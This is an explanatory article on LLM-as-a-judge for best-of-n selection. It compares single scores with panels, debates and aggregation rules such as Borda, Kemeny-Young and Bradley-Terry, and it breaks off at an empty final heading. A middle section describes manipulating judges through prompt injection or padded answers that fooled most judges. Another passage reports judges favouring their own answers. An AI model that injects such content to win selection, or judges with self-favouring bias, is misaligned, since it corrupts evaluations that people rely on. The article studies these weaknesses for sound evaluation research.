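# Combining several model judges or trusting a single score when selecting generated text

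## How models judge and select generated text

Best-of-n selection is a simple way to get better text out of a language model. The model generates n candidate answers to the same prompt, and the system keeps the one that a judge rates highest. Human judges are slow and expensive, so the judge is usually another language model prompted to score or compare texts, called a model judge. Researchers call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge". *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes using a judge's scores in reasoning tasks either to steer a model's training or to pick the best of several finished outputs, as in best-of-n selection.

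A system can select text using a single score from one judge, or it can query several judges and combine their judgments. The choice affects which text is selected, how good that text appears to be, and what someone would have to do to rig the result.

### From four candidates to one

Suppose a user asks a chatbot why the sky is blue, and the system generates four answers, A to D. A program puts answer A into a judging prompt, along with the user's question and a rubric that gives the criteria, scale and output format. In a typical prompt from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), the judge must consider factors such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, begin with a short explanation, and finish with a rating from 1 to 10 inside double square brackets.

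The judge generates its explanation and rating as ordinary text. A small program, the parser, then finds the brackets in that text and extracts the number. The system repeats this for B, C and D and keeps the candidate with the highest number. Suppose the results are 7, 8, 8 and 5. Each is a single-pass score, meaning the score one judge gives one text in one run, used without averaging it or combining it with other scores. B and C tie, so the system needs a way to choose between them, which could be as simple as the order in which the answers arrived.

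The parser can decide which answer is selected. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) counts it as part of the judge, because a parser typically returns a fixed value such as zero when the judge refuses or its output is malformed. Answer B could be the best of the four and still finish last because the judge's output lacked a bracket. The same judge can also give the same text different scores on different runs, which is called repeat variation. *RoPoLL* notes that this can happen even at temperature zero, the setting that is supposed to remove randomness, because the serving software and the exact formatting of the prompt still affect the score.

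There is also more than one way to get a score from a judge. Before the judge outputs "8", it assigns a probability to every possible rating, and "8" is the most likely one. If it puts 60% on 8, 30% on 7 and 10% on 9 for answer B, and 60% on 8, 10% on 7 and 30% on 9 for answer C, the most likely rating is 8 for both. The probability-weighted mean is 7.8 for B and 8.2 for C, so the mean breaks the tie. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the two methods across four judge models and several prompt styles, and the mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. Computing the mean still takes only one run of one judge, but it requires access to the judge's token probabilities.

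### Scoring, comparing and ordering

The sky-blue example uses pointwise judging, where the judge reads one text at a time and gives it an absolute score. In pairwise judging, the judge reads two texts and picks the better one or declares a tie. In listwise judging, it reads the whole set and ranks the texts. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes the three methods by whether the judge compares one text, two texts, or more than two.

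The number of model calls varies considerably by method. Scoring four candidates pointwise takes four calls, and ranking them listwise takes one. Comparing them pairwise takes twelve, because they form six pairs and a careful system judges each pair in both orders. With sixteen candidates, pairwise comparison takes 240 calls.

Showing a judge both orders guards against position bias, the tendency to favour whichever text comes first (or, for some judges, second). Zheng and colleagues tested for this bias by calling GPT-3.5 twice on each question to get pairs of similar answers from one model, like those that best-of-n selection has to choose between. They showed every pair to three judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time, GPT-3.5 46.2% and Claude-v1 only 23.8%. Their remedy was to count a win only if the same answer won in both orders, and to call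 everything else a tie. Those judges are long out of date, but Wang and colleagues still take the precaution of querying their judges in both orders.

Pointwise scoring avoids the problem because there is no second text to favour. But Zheng and colleagues observe that it may miss small differences between answers, and that absolute scores are likely to shift more than relative verdicts when the judge model changes.

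The most accurate format depends on the judge. Wang and colleagues tested judges on RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs of answers with a known winner, and gave half credit for ties. GPT-4o was 90.5% accurate when it compared the two answers directly and 88.0% when it scored them separately. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B did better with separate scores (79.3%) than with direct comparison (74.2%). Listwise judging also did well, at least with a strong judge. On another benchmark, GPT-4o got 86 to 87% of pairs right when it ordered the whole list and about 83% when it scored answers separately. However, ordering the list directly showed the most position bias of the listwise methods they tried.

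The format of the judges' output also limits how a system can combine it. The system can combine several judges' numbers into a consensus score for each text, such as the mean or median, and their orders into a consensus ranking of the candidates.

### Repeated runs, panels and debates

People use the word "ensemble" for three quite different arrangements of judges.

One method is to run the same judge several times on the same text and average the scores. Gu and colleagues cite a benchmark that takes the mean of ten runs. Averaging reduces variation between runs, but it does not correct a bias that the judge has on every run, such as overrating long answers.

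A panel is several different judge models that assess the same texts without receiving one another's verdicts. They normally share a rubric and a parser. Different models may have different quirks that partly cancel when their scores are combined, but how much they cancel depends on how much the judges' errors overlap. Unlike a single score, a panel also shows how far the judges disagree, measured as the distance between their scores for the same text.

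In a debate, the judges read one another's verdicts before they settle on a final one. In *PRD* (Li, Patel and Du, 2023), two models each reviewed a pair of answers, then discussed them for up to four turns. On 140 long-form questions, GPT-4 alone agreed with human experts 72.9% of the time and Claude 67.1%. When GPT-4 opened the discussion, agreement was 74.3%, or about two more questions than GPT-4 alone. GPT-4 never changed its verdict when it spoke first and the two models had disagreed at the start. Acharya and colleagues remark that such methods make judges dependent on one another by design. Two matching verdicts therefore carry less information after a debate than from a panel, because one judge may have followed the other.

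### Where the practice came from

Developers were already using GPT-4 as a judge in early 2023, but Zheng and colleagues made the first systematic case for it. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions. They then collected answers from six chatbots and had 58 people, mostly graduate students, vote on pairs of answers. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the voters 85% of the time, and the voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures fell to 66% and 63%.

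The headline agreement rate somewhat overstates how reliable the judge is for best-of-n selection. Agreement ranged from about 70% when two chatbots were closely matched to nearly 100% when one was far better. Best-of-n candidates usually come from one model, so the lower end of that range probably applies.

Within weeks, researchers were asking whether one judge was enough. The same paper by Li and colleagues that tried debates also introduced peer ranking, in which a group of models answer questions and judge one another's answers. All judges start with equal weight. Each then gains or loses weight according to how well its own answers fare, and the calculation repeats until the weights settle. On 80 open-ended questions, the weighted vote matched human preferences 67.3% of the time, compared with 64.3% for GPT-4 alone. The vote mostly reflected the judgments of GPT-4 and Claude, which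 together ended up with 86.5% of the weight.

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of using a panel of cheap models as judges. It compared a panel of three small models from different companies (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5) with GPT-4, the default judge at the time. In the question-answering tests, each judge marked an answer correct or incorrect against a reference, and the panel's verdict was the majority vote. The table gives agreement with human annotators as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

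| Question set | GPT-4 | Best of the three small judges | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.627 | 0.749 (Haiku) | 0.763 |
| TriviaQA | 0.841 | 0.902 (Command R) | 0.906 |
| HotpotQA, single-hop | 0.830 | 0.873 (Haiku) | 0.867 |
| Natural Questions, prompt tuned for GPT-4 | 0.725 | 0.757 (Haiku) | 0.699 |
| Bamboogle, multi-hop | not reported | 0.898 (Haiku) | 0.896 |
| HotpotQA, multi-hop | not reported | 0.886 (Command R) | 0.871 |

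With the common prompt, the panel beat GPT-4 on all three datasets for which Verga and colleagues report both, and it cost between an eighth and a seventh as much. But part of GPT-4's deficit came from the prompt. When they told the judges not to overthink and just to match the answer to the reference, GPT-4 improved sharply, GPT-3.5 fell steeply to 0.509, and the panel dropped below GPT-4.

The panel does less well against its own best member, beating it in two of six rows by at most 0.014. But the best small judge is Haiku in four rows and Command R in two, and a developer without human labels can't tell in advance which it will be. Using all three loses little accuracy in most of these tests, and the exception is the one where a single member failed badly.

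Verga and colleagues also averaged the panel's scores to rank whole chatbots. Their ranking correlated at 0.917 with a leaderboard based on human votes, compared with 0.817 for GPT-4's ranking. This result applies less readily to choosing among texts, because many individual mistakes average out over the 500 prompts behind a chatbot ranking, whereas best-of-n selection has to be right on each prompt separately. None of these three founding papers measured the quality of the text that judges pick from several candidates.

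### Attacks on a judge and attacks through the text

Al Masoud and colleagues group together all attempts to manipulate a judge's behaviour. This is reasonable for a single judge, since a wrong score has the same effect however it was caused, but with a panel it matters where the manipulation enters.

An attack on a judge corrupts one judge or its output, for example by tampering with the model or overwriting the score it returns. Accidents can have the same effect, as when a parser returns zero or a judge gives everything top marks. Acharya and colleagues model all of these as a judge that, with some probability, returns an arbitrary score instead of its actual estimate. The text is unchanged and the other judges still work, so a suitable combining rule can limit the damage as long as most of the judges are working correctly.

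An attack through the text puts misleading content in the candidate, where every judge reads it. The content may be an explicit instruction to choose that candidate, known as a prompt injection, or just padding. Zheng and colleagues tested padding in 2023. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the items without adding information, and inserted the rephrased items before the originals. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases (91.3%), while GPT-4 preferred it in two.

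A majority vote among those three judges would have chosen the padded text for at least 19 of the 23 answers, because Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 must have failed together on at least that many. GPT-4 alone chose it twice. The majority would have been wrong even though every judge was working normally. The sample is small and the models are old, but the same arithmetic applies to any panel whose members share a weakness.

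### What a choice of method has to answer for

The case for a panel over a single score depends partly on stability, meaning whether the same candidate would still win if the system reran the judges, replaced one of them, or came under either type of attack. It also depends on how far apart the candidates' final scores are. If two judges give one answer 9 and 3 and another answer 6 and 6, both answers average 6, so the mean gives no reason to prefer either.

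The winning text's score is a convenient estimate of its quality, but it may be too high. The system selected the text for its high score, which may partly reflect luck or a judge's mistake. Whether a consensus of judges gives a more accurate estimate than a single judging pass is a separate question from whether it selects a better text.

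## Rules for combining several judges

A panel produces several scores for each text, but the system has to end up with one winner. The rule that gets it there can decide the outcome. Suppose three judges score three candidates from 1 to 10:

| Text | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Mean | Median | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 5 | 7.0 | 6 | 3 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6.67 | 7 | 4 |
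| C | 4 | 8 | 4 | 5.33 | 4 | 2 |

Judge 1 alone would pick A, Judge 2 would pick C and Judge 3 would pick B. The mean picks A, while the median and the Borda count, a ranking rule explained below, both pick B. The results differ because each rule uses a different part of the nine scores.

### Means and medians

The mean of K judges' scores is their sum divided by K. It depends on how far apart the scores are. A wins because Judge 1 scored it three points higher than B, while Judges 2 and 3 each scored B only one point higher than A.

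Averaging the scores only makes sense if a point is worth the same from every judge. Judge 1's scores run from 4 to 10, while those of Judges 2 and 3 span only two points each, so Judge 1 affects the average more. Rescaling each judge's scores so that its lowest becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1 removes this difference. The means are then 0.50 for A, 0.67 for B and 0.33 for C, and B wins. But rescaling can also discard useful information, since Judge 1 may have used a wide range because A really is much better. And if a judge scores all the candidates nearly the same, rescaling stretches those tiny differences to the full range.

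The median is the middle score in ranked order, or the mean of the middle two if the number of judges is even. It stays on the original rating scale but ignores how far the other scores are from it. If Judge 1 lowered A's score from 10 to 7, for example, A's median would still be 6. A trimmed mean is a compromise between the mean and the median. It drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest. With three judges and one score dropped at each end, it equals the median.

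The mean and the median both minimize the total distance to the judges' scores, but the mean uses squared distance and the median uses absolute distance. Squaring gives large distances extra weight, so one distant score can shift the mean a lot.

The geometric median extends this idea to judges that return several scores per text, such as accuracy, clarity and depth. Each judge's scores form a point in space, and the geometric median is the point y with the smallest total straight-line distance to the judges' points x₁ to x_K:

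y = the point that minimises ‖y − x₁‖ + ‖y − x₂‖ + … + ‖y − x_K‖

Suppose three judges score one text on three criteria as (9, 3, 3), (3, 9, 3) and (3, 3, 9). Taking the median of each criterion separately gives (3, 3, 3), which is worse than any judge's report. The geometric median is (5, 5, 5). Acharya and colleagues prefer it to separate medians because it treats each judge's scores as a unit, and to the trimmed mean because it doesn't require choosing how many scores to drop. It is also less affected by corrupted judges than the mean is. If each judge gives only one overall score, as in the example of A, B and C, the geometric median is the ordinary median.

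### Majority votes

In a majority vote, each judge gives a label, such as correct or incorrect, and the panel returns the label chosen by more than half of them. This suits questions with a right answer but is less suited to choosing among texts of varying quality. If each judge votes for its favourite, A, B and C tie with one vote each. If each judge instead passes any text it scores 7 or higher, only B gets a majority, but lowering the pass mark to 6 lets A through as well. Pass-or-fail voting ignores any difference in score between texts on the same side of the pass mark.

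Even where voting fits the task, it may add little to a good judge. *SLMJury* (2026) tested all ten possible panels of three from its five most accurate small judge models, using questions with definite answers. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time, the worst panel 88.82%, and the best single judge 89.55%. The paper's explanation is that judges this accurate share most of their errors, so the other two seldom outvote a mistaken judge.

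### Borda counts

Ranking rules use only the order in which each judge places the texts. One such rule, the Borda count, gives a text n − r points for rank r among n texts, so first place out of three earns two points and last place earns none. If Judge 1 ranks three texts A > B > C, Judge 2 ranks them C > B > A, and Judge 3 ranks them B > A > C, then B wins with 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 points, ahead of A with 3 and C with 2, because no judge puts it last.

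Sorting the texts by average rank gives the same order, as long as every judge ranks every text. Khan (2026) merged the rankings of five models this way in *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models*, but cautions that the result shows the models' preferences, which may differ from people's.

A ranking rule removes the problem of judges using the scale differently, since Judge 1's ranking counts the same whether it gives A a 10 or an 8. However, Borda treats all gaps between neighbouring ranks as equal. Judge 1 put A three points ahead of B and Judge 3 put B one point ahead of A, yet each preference is worth one Borda point. Even if Judge 1 had found a serious factual error in B, its preference would count no more than Judge 3's.

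*Synthesizing Behaviorally-Grounded Reasoning Chains* (Theerthala, 2025) used Borda points to combine two judges' repeated rankings of answers to 504 personal-finance questions. The limits it lists for this method include the assumption that gaps between adjacent ranks are equal, and rank reversal, where adding or removing a candidate changes the order of the others.

Adding two texts to the example shows this. Suppose the system also generates D, which the judges score 9, 3 and 3, and E, which they score 8, 2 and 2. Judge 1 places both between A and B, while Judges 2 and 3 place both at the bottom. With five texts, first place earns four points. A gets 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 and B gets 1 + 3 + 4 = 8, so A now wins, even though no judge has changed its scores for A or B and neither new text comes close to winning.

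This is awkward for best-of-n selection, where the number of candidates usually depends on the budget. Generating a few more poor answers can change which good one the system keeps. The mean and median avoid this problem if the judges score each text separately, because each text's scores then don't depend on the other candidates.

### Kemeny-Young

The Kemeny-Young method selects the ranking that disagrees least with the judges' rankings. It measures the disagreement between two rankings by counting the pairs of texts they place in opposite order, which is known as the Kendall tau distance. Of all possible rankings, it selects the one with the smallest total distance to the judges' rankings.

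Three texts have six possible orders. The order B, A, C differs from Judge 1's ranking on one pair (A and B), from Judge 2's on two pairs and from Judge 3's on none, for a total of 3. The totals for the other five orders run from 4 to 6, so the consensus ranking is B, A, C.

Under Kemeny-Young, B would also win after D and E joined the set. Two of the three judges prefer B to A, a majority prefers B to each of the other texts, and Kemeny-Young always ranks such a text first. When the majorities run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the ranking must contradict at least one of them, and which one can depend on the other texts in the set. Kemeny-Young is therefore less prone to rank reversal than Borda, but not immune.

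The method also takes a lot of computation to apply exactly. Sixteen candidates have about 21 trillion possible orders, and no known algorithm is fast on every large case. A program can first check whether one text beats all the others head to head. If one does, best-of-n selection can choose it without ranking the rest.

In *LLMs Judge Themselves*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested eight ranking rules against human preferences and adopted Kemeny-Young. Three versions of GPT-4o and three Claude models answered each question, and each then ranked all six anonymised answers, including its own. The researchers merged the six rankings and measured how well the result correlated with the models' order on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes. The table shows results for one set of general questions. Copeland ranks texts by how many others each one beats in a majority vote.

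| Rule | Mean correlation | Median correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Kemeny-Young | 0.367 | 0.571 |
| Copeland | 0.342 | 0.514 |
| Borda | 0.302 | 0.514 |
| Average rank | 0.300 | 0.504 |
| Best single judge on each measure | 0.313 | 0.371 |

Kemeny-Young has the highest median and mean correlations. Its advantage over a single judge is large in the median but small in the mean, where Borda falls slightly behind the best judge. A difference of a few hundredths in the mean is small given that correlations on individual questions ranged from −0.77 to 1.

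Results were more consistent on the study's seven established benchmarks. Kemeny-Young's mean correlation was higher than Borda's on all seven and higher than the best single judge's on six, by 0.02 to 0.05. Its median correlation was higher than the best judge's on two benchmarks, equal on four and lower on one. This comparison puts the consensus at somewhat of a disadvantage, since the best judge for each benchmark was chosen after the results were known.

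A bigger problem for text selection is the human ranking used as the reference. Chatbot Arena ranks models by how voters judge them overall, and Gao and colleagues used that one order for every question in a benchmark. If a generally weaker model wrote the best answer to a question, a panel that correctly ranked that answer first would score lower. The study is therefore better evidence about ranking models than about choosing a text.

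Removing each model's vote on itself shows how much judges that favour their own work affect the combined ranking. On the general questions, Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked its own answers 3.0 on average (lower is better), while the other models ranked them 3.9. Without the self-votes, Haiku's place in the Kemeny-Young consensus barely moved, from 3.98 to 4.02, while the newest GPT-4o slipped further, from 2.40 to 2.71. One self-favouring judge in six does limited harm, though it could matter when two candidates are close.

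### The Bradley-Terry model

When judges compare texts in pairs, a system can use the Bradley-Terry model to turn the comparisons into one score per text. The model gives each text a strength s and assumes that text i beats text j with probability

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

Two texts of equal strength each win half the time, and a text that is stronger by 1 wins about 73% of the time. A program searches for the strengths that make the observed verdicts most likely.

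In the example, two of the three judges prefer B to A, two prefer A to C, and two prefer B to C. The best-fitting strengths are 0.47 for B, 0 for A and −0.47 for C, so B wins. The model predicts that B beats A 62% of the time and beats C 72% of the time, although B got 67% of the judges' votes against each. The predictions differ because the model gives each text a single strength, and with A's strength between the other two, B's lead over C must be larger than its lead over A.

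This "hard" version uses only who won each comparison. A "soft" version uses the judge's probabilities, so a 95% preference counts for more than a 55% one. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) show in *Who can we trust?* that fitting the soft model to a whole panel is the same as averaging the judges' probabilities for each pair and then fitting the model once. Soft Bradley-Terry therefore still takes a mean that weights every judge equally.

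If the judges compare every pair, the model doesn't change the order. The hard version ranks texts by their number of wins, which in the example are 4, 3 and 2, the same as their Borda points. The soft version ranks them by their average probability of winning. The model is more useful when some comparisons are missing, because it accounts for the strength of each text's opponents. A system can therefore skip many of the calls needed to compare every pair.

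Every version loses some information, because a judge may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of strengths can reproduce such a cycle. Qian and colleagues treat frequent cycles as a sign that a judge is unreliable, which suggests a way to weight judges without asking people which ones are good.

### Weighting judges by reliability

The simplest reliability rule is a weighted mean. If judge i has estimated reliability rᵢ, its weight is

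wᵢ = rᵢ / (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_K)

and the consensus score is the sum of each score times its weight. Suppose Judge 1 has a reliability of 0.4 and the other two have 0.8 each. The weights are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, which give A a score of 6.4, B 6.6 and C 5.6. B now wins. Between A and B, A leads only if Judge 1 has more than a quarter of the weight, so a modest change in the estimated reliabilities can reverse the choice. The weighted mean still keeps distances, and it is only as good as those estimates.

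Qian and colleagues estimate reliability from the comparisons themselves. Their model, BT-σ, divides the difference in strength by a separate number σ for each judge:

P(judge k prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ)/σₖ)

A small σ means the judge's preferences are sharp and fit the shared ranking well, while a large σ means they are noisy or contradictory. The program fits the strengths and the σ values together, with no human labels. When every pair has been compared, the resulting order is the same as ranking by a weighted average of the judges' win probabilities, with weights proportional to 1/σ.

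To test it, the researchers had eight small open models (roughly 3 to 9 billion parameters) compare every pair among 16 summaries of each of 100 news articles. They then correlated the resulting order of the summaries with human scores. This task is much closer to best-of-n selection than ranking chatbots is, because the judges must tell apart texts written from the same source.

| Method | Rank correlation with human scores |
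|---|---|
| All eight judges, average win probability | 0.452 |
| All eight judges, hard Bradley-Terry | 0.473 |
| All eight judges, soft Bradley-Terry | 0.494 |
| All eight judges, BT-σ | 0.505 |
| Gemma-2-9B alone, soft Bradley-Terry | 0.504 |

Reliability weighting raised the panel from 0.494 to 0.505, about level with its best member. That is still useful, because the weakest judge, Llama-3.2-3B, reached only 0.157 on its own. BT-σ also did slightly better than a version that used human labels to calibrate each judge (0.502). On a second dataset, of conversational replies, BT-σ averaged 0.598 across four criteria, compared with 0.585 for soft Bradley-Terry.

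The larger jump from 0.452 to 0.494 is harder to attribute to the Bradley-Terry model, because when all pairs are compared, the soft model must give the same order as averaging the same probabilities. Position bias is a likelier cause. Qian and colleagues averaged each pair's two presentation orders before fitting the Bradley-Terry models, but describe their averaging baseline as using the judges' probabilities directly. If the baseline did not average the two orders, most of the improvement came from correcting the inputs and only a little from a better rule for combining judges.

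Reliability weighting of this kind depends on consistency, and a judge can be consistently wrong. If most of the panel steadily prefers longer summaries, their preferences are consistent with one another, so BT-σ won't reduce their weight. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that no method without outside information can tell such a majority from a correct one. Their method also needs token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

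Human labels can help avoid the first problem. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a system called Jury-on-Demand that estimates how reliable each judge will be on each text. For each of ten judges, they trained a small model on texts that people had already scored. The model predicts from features such as length, readability and topic whether the judge's score will be close to the human one. For a new text, the system picks the judges with the highest predicted reliability and takes the weighted mean of their scores, using the formula above.

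The researchers tested Jury-on-Demand on summaries and on answers written from retrieved documents. They repeated each experiment ten times with different splits of the data and measured agreement with human scores by Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly. In judging whether answers stuck to their source documents, Jury-on-Demand reached 0.68, compared with 0.65 for a panel with fixed weights learned from human scores, 0.63 for the best single judge, and 0.58 for a plain average of all ten judges.

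On whether answers were complete, the results for individual datasets were:

| Dataset | Jury-on-Demand | Plain average of ten | Fixed learned weights | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| ASQA | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| QASPER | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.43 |

The plain average scores lower than the best single judge on all three datasets. The margins are small compared with the variation between runs (standard deviations of about 0.03 to 0.09), and the best judge is a different model in each row. Still, adding judges to an average doesn't guarantee an improvement. Fixed weights did even worse here, though they helped on the other task.

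That pattern supports the idea that a judge's reliability varies from text to text. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, did about as well as other judges on short answers but gave too many top marks to long ones, and the system chose it less often for those. The weighting formula may matter much less than leaving out the weak judges. If three selected judges have predicted reliabilities of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70, their weights are 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31, which is almost a plain average.

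The drawback is that the system needs human scores for the kind of text being judged. When Li and colleagues trained it on some subject areas and tested it on others, only some of what it had learned carried over.

### Debate as a route to consensus

Judges can debate each other instead of scoring independently and having a formula combine their scores. *PRD* found a slight gain from debate, but more recent tests are less encouraging.

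*Beyond Consensus* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared a single judge with debating judges on 600 Korean essays and 700 news summaries. The study used GPT-4o-mini, three sizes of Gemma 3 and two of Qwen3.5 as judges. In the main debate, the researchers told one copy of a model to be strict and another to be lenient. Both scored the text from 1 to 5 on each criterion, then read each other's scores and reasons and revised their own over four further rounds. The final score was the mean of their last two scores.

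The researchers also ran the strict judge alone, a debate between two neutral copies, and a strict-lenient debate in which the judges saw each other's reasons but no numbers. The table shows results averaged over the six models. Error is the root-mean-square distance from the human scores (lower is better), and correlation is the rank correlation with those scores (higher is better).

| Method | Essays: error | Essays: correlation | Summaries: error | Summaries: correlation |
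|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 0.644 | 0.504 | 0.682 | 0.458 |
| Strict judge alone | 0.973 | 0.499 | 0.884 | 0.447 |
| Neutral debate | 0.733 | 0.451 | 0.687 | 0.447 |
| Strict-lenient debate | 0.935 | 0.424 | 0.813 | 0.409 |
| Strict-lenient debate, numbers hidden | 1.040 | 0.399 | 0.994 | 0.368 |

The single judge did best on every measure. Song and colleagues blame the strict role, and they have a good case as far as the size of the scores is concerned. On the essays, the strict judge alone scored 0.75 points below the human average and the lenient judge 0.09 above it. Averaging the two would have put the panel 0.33 below, but debating left it 0.59 below because the lenient judge gave way more than the strict one.

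For selecting texts, though, correlation matters more than error, because a judge that marks everything down by the same amount still picks the same winner. The strict judge working alone gave scores that were far too low, but its ranking was statistically indistinguishable from the neutral judge's. Rankings got worse when the judges debated. Even the neutral debate lost 0.053 of correlation on the essays, about two thirds of what the strict-lenient debate lost, though it lost only 0.011 on the summaries. Removing the strict and lenient roles therefore repairs most of the damage to the scores, but not necessarily the damage to the ranking.

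Individual models varied somewhat around the averages. GPT-4o-mini declined most, with its correlation on essays falling from 0.516 to 0.315 in the strict-lenient debate. The larger Qwen model did slightly better after a neutral debate on both tasks. The strict-lenient debate lowered the correlation in ten of the twelve combinations of model and task.

Using different models for the two debate roles didn't help either. None of the four pairings that Song and colleagues tried had a lower error than Gemma 3 27B alone. *SLMJury* reports a similar result on questions with definite answers, where every debate was less accurate than its strongest participant alone, by 0.69 to 3.29 percentage points. Most of the judges in both studies were small, so stronger models might be more likely to keep a correct answer when another judge is wrong.

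Debate also takes many model calls. Two judges and five rounds of scoring use ten calls per text, enough to collect ten independent scores instead. Song and colleagues did not test that alternative, which would be the fairer comparison for anyone deciding how to use the same number of calls.

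## Random error and shared error among judges

Every rule for combining judges relies on their mistakes partly cancelling out. The classic argument that they will is the Condorcet jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each judge is right more often than chance and the judges err independently, a majority vote becomes more accurate as the panel grows, and approaches certainty. Independence here means that one judge's mistake about a text doesn't make the others more likely to be wrong about it.

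Suppose a question has two possible answers and each judge is independently right 70% of the time. A majority of three judges is right 78% of the time, a majority of nine 90%, and a majority of 25 98%. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority is less accurate than a single judge, and a majority of nine is right 27% of the time.

Model judges usually satisfy the first premise on average, doing better than chance, but most of them can still do worse than chance on particular kinds of text. The padded answers that fooled two of three judges in 2023 are an example. Adding more judges with the same weakness would have made the wrong verdict more likely.

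The independence premise is harder to satisfy. To test it, it helps to split a judge's score into three parts:

score = quality of the text + the judge's lasting error on that text + random variation in that run

Repeated runs average out only the last part, while a panel can also average out lasting errors that its members don't share.

### How much one judge changes from run to run

Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, measured random error by having four judges repeat each judgment ten times at temperature zero, with the model version and answers fixed. The judges compared answers from ten models with a fixed baseline answer on two benchmarks, Arena-Hard (500 difficult user prompts) and AlpacaEval 2 (805 prompts). They also scored answers to MT-Bench questions one at a time. The table shows how often two runs gave different results. For MT-Bench, the result is which of two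 models' answers scored higher. A change to or from a tie counts as a different result on all three benchmarks.

| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench, first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 5.39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 12.15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed | 14.71% |

The MT-Bench column is closest to pointwise best-of-n selection and has the highest rate for every judge. The changes are concentrated in a minority of cases. On Arena-Hard, Gemini gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5% of comparisons, and on the other 12.5%, any two runs disagreed about 40% of the time.

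Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, found a higher rate with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The judge compared the same fixed answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini three times, on 500 prompts from a newer version of Arena-Hard. GPT-4.1 mini's overall score stayed between 52.8 and 54.0 out of 100, but the result changed between a win, a loss and a tie across runs on 21.2% of prompts. The two studies' rates aren't directly comparable, because Yorke averaged two five-level verdicts per prompt, one for each order of the answers, and a small shift in either could turn a tie into a win.

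The overall score barely moved because the changes cancelled out. Between Yorke's first two runs, the verdict changed on 105 prompts, 56 in favour of GPT-4.1 mini and 49 in favour of o3-mini. Likewise, none of the models Ayyagari tested went from an overall win to an overall loss against the baseline on any rerun. Best-of-n selection makes a separate choice for every prompt, so changes on different prompts don't cancel out.

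Close calls are the most likely to change when a judge is rerun. In Yorke's data, a rerun changed 43.4% of the outcomes that started as exact ties, but only about 5% of those with the clearest margins. Best-of-n candidates are often close calls. A change in ranking does little harm when the candidates are equally good, but it matters when one has a flaw that the judge notices only on some runs.

Repeated runs can reduce this variation. If a judge prefers B to A on 70% of runs, a majority of nine runs will favour B 90% of the time. The arithmetic is the same as for a jury, but the runs converge on the judge's usual verdict, which may be wrong. If A is the better text, using nine runs instead of one raises the chance of error from 70% to 90%.

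Low variation across repeated runs isn't evidence that a judge is accurate. When Yorke told GPT-4.1 to give a verdict without reasoning, the share of outcomes that changed on a rerun fell from 21.2% to 5.6%. But the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%, which explains part of the gain in consistency.

Judgments vary more between different judges than between repeated runs of the same judge. GPT-4.1's repeated runs agreed at a kappa of 0.763, while the kappas between GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ranged from 0.435 to 0.549. The comparison is rough because Yorke ran the other two judges only once, months earlier and with different settings. Still, it suggests that judges make sizeable errors that persist across runs and differ from judge to judge, so a panel could average some of them out.

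### The effective number of judges

How much a panel gains depends on how strongly its members' errors are correlated. Suppose there are N judges, each judge's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of their errors has N variance terms and N(N − 1) covariance terms of ρσ² each. Dividing by N² gives the variance of their mean:

variance of the mean error = σ² × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

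With n fully independent judges, the variance would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of judges:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

A panel of N judges is equivalent to N independent judges when their mean error correlation, ρ, is 0, and to one judge when ρ is 1. Nine judges with a ρ of 0.391 are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18 independent judges.

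Suppose each judge is typically off by one point. The mean of nine judges would be off by about 0.33 points if their errors were independent, but by 0.68 if their errors had a correlation of ρ = 0.391. Adding more judges can't reduce this below 0.63, because the effective number of independent judges can never exceed 1/ρ, or about 2.6. Five judges are already equivalent to 1.95 independent ones.

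The formula simplifies by treating every pair of judges alike, and it describes the precision of an average, not the chance that a majority vote is right. Using it also requires known correct answers, since without them nobody can tell whether judges agree because they are right or because they share an error.

### Nine judges worth about two

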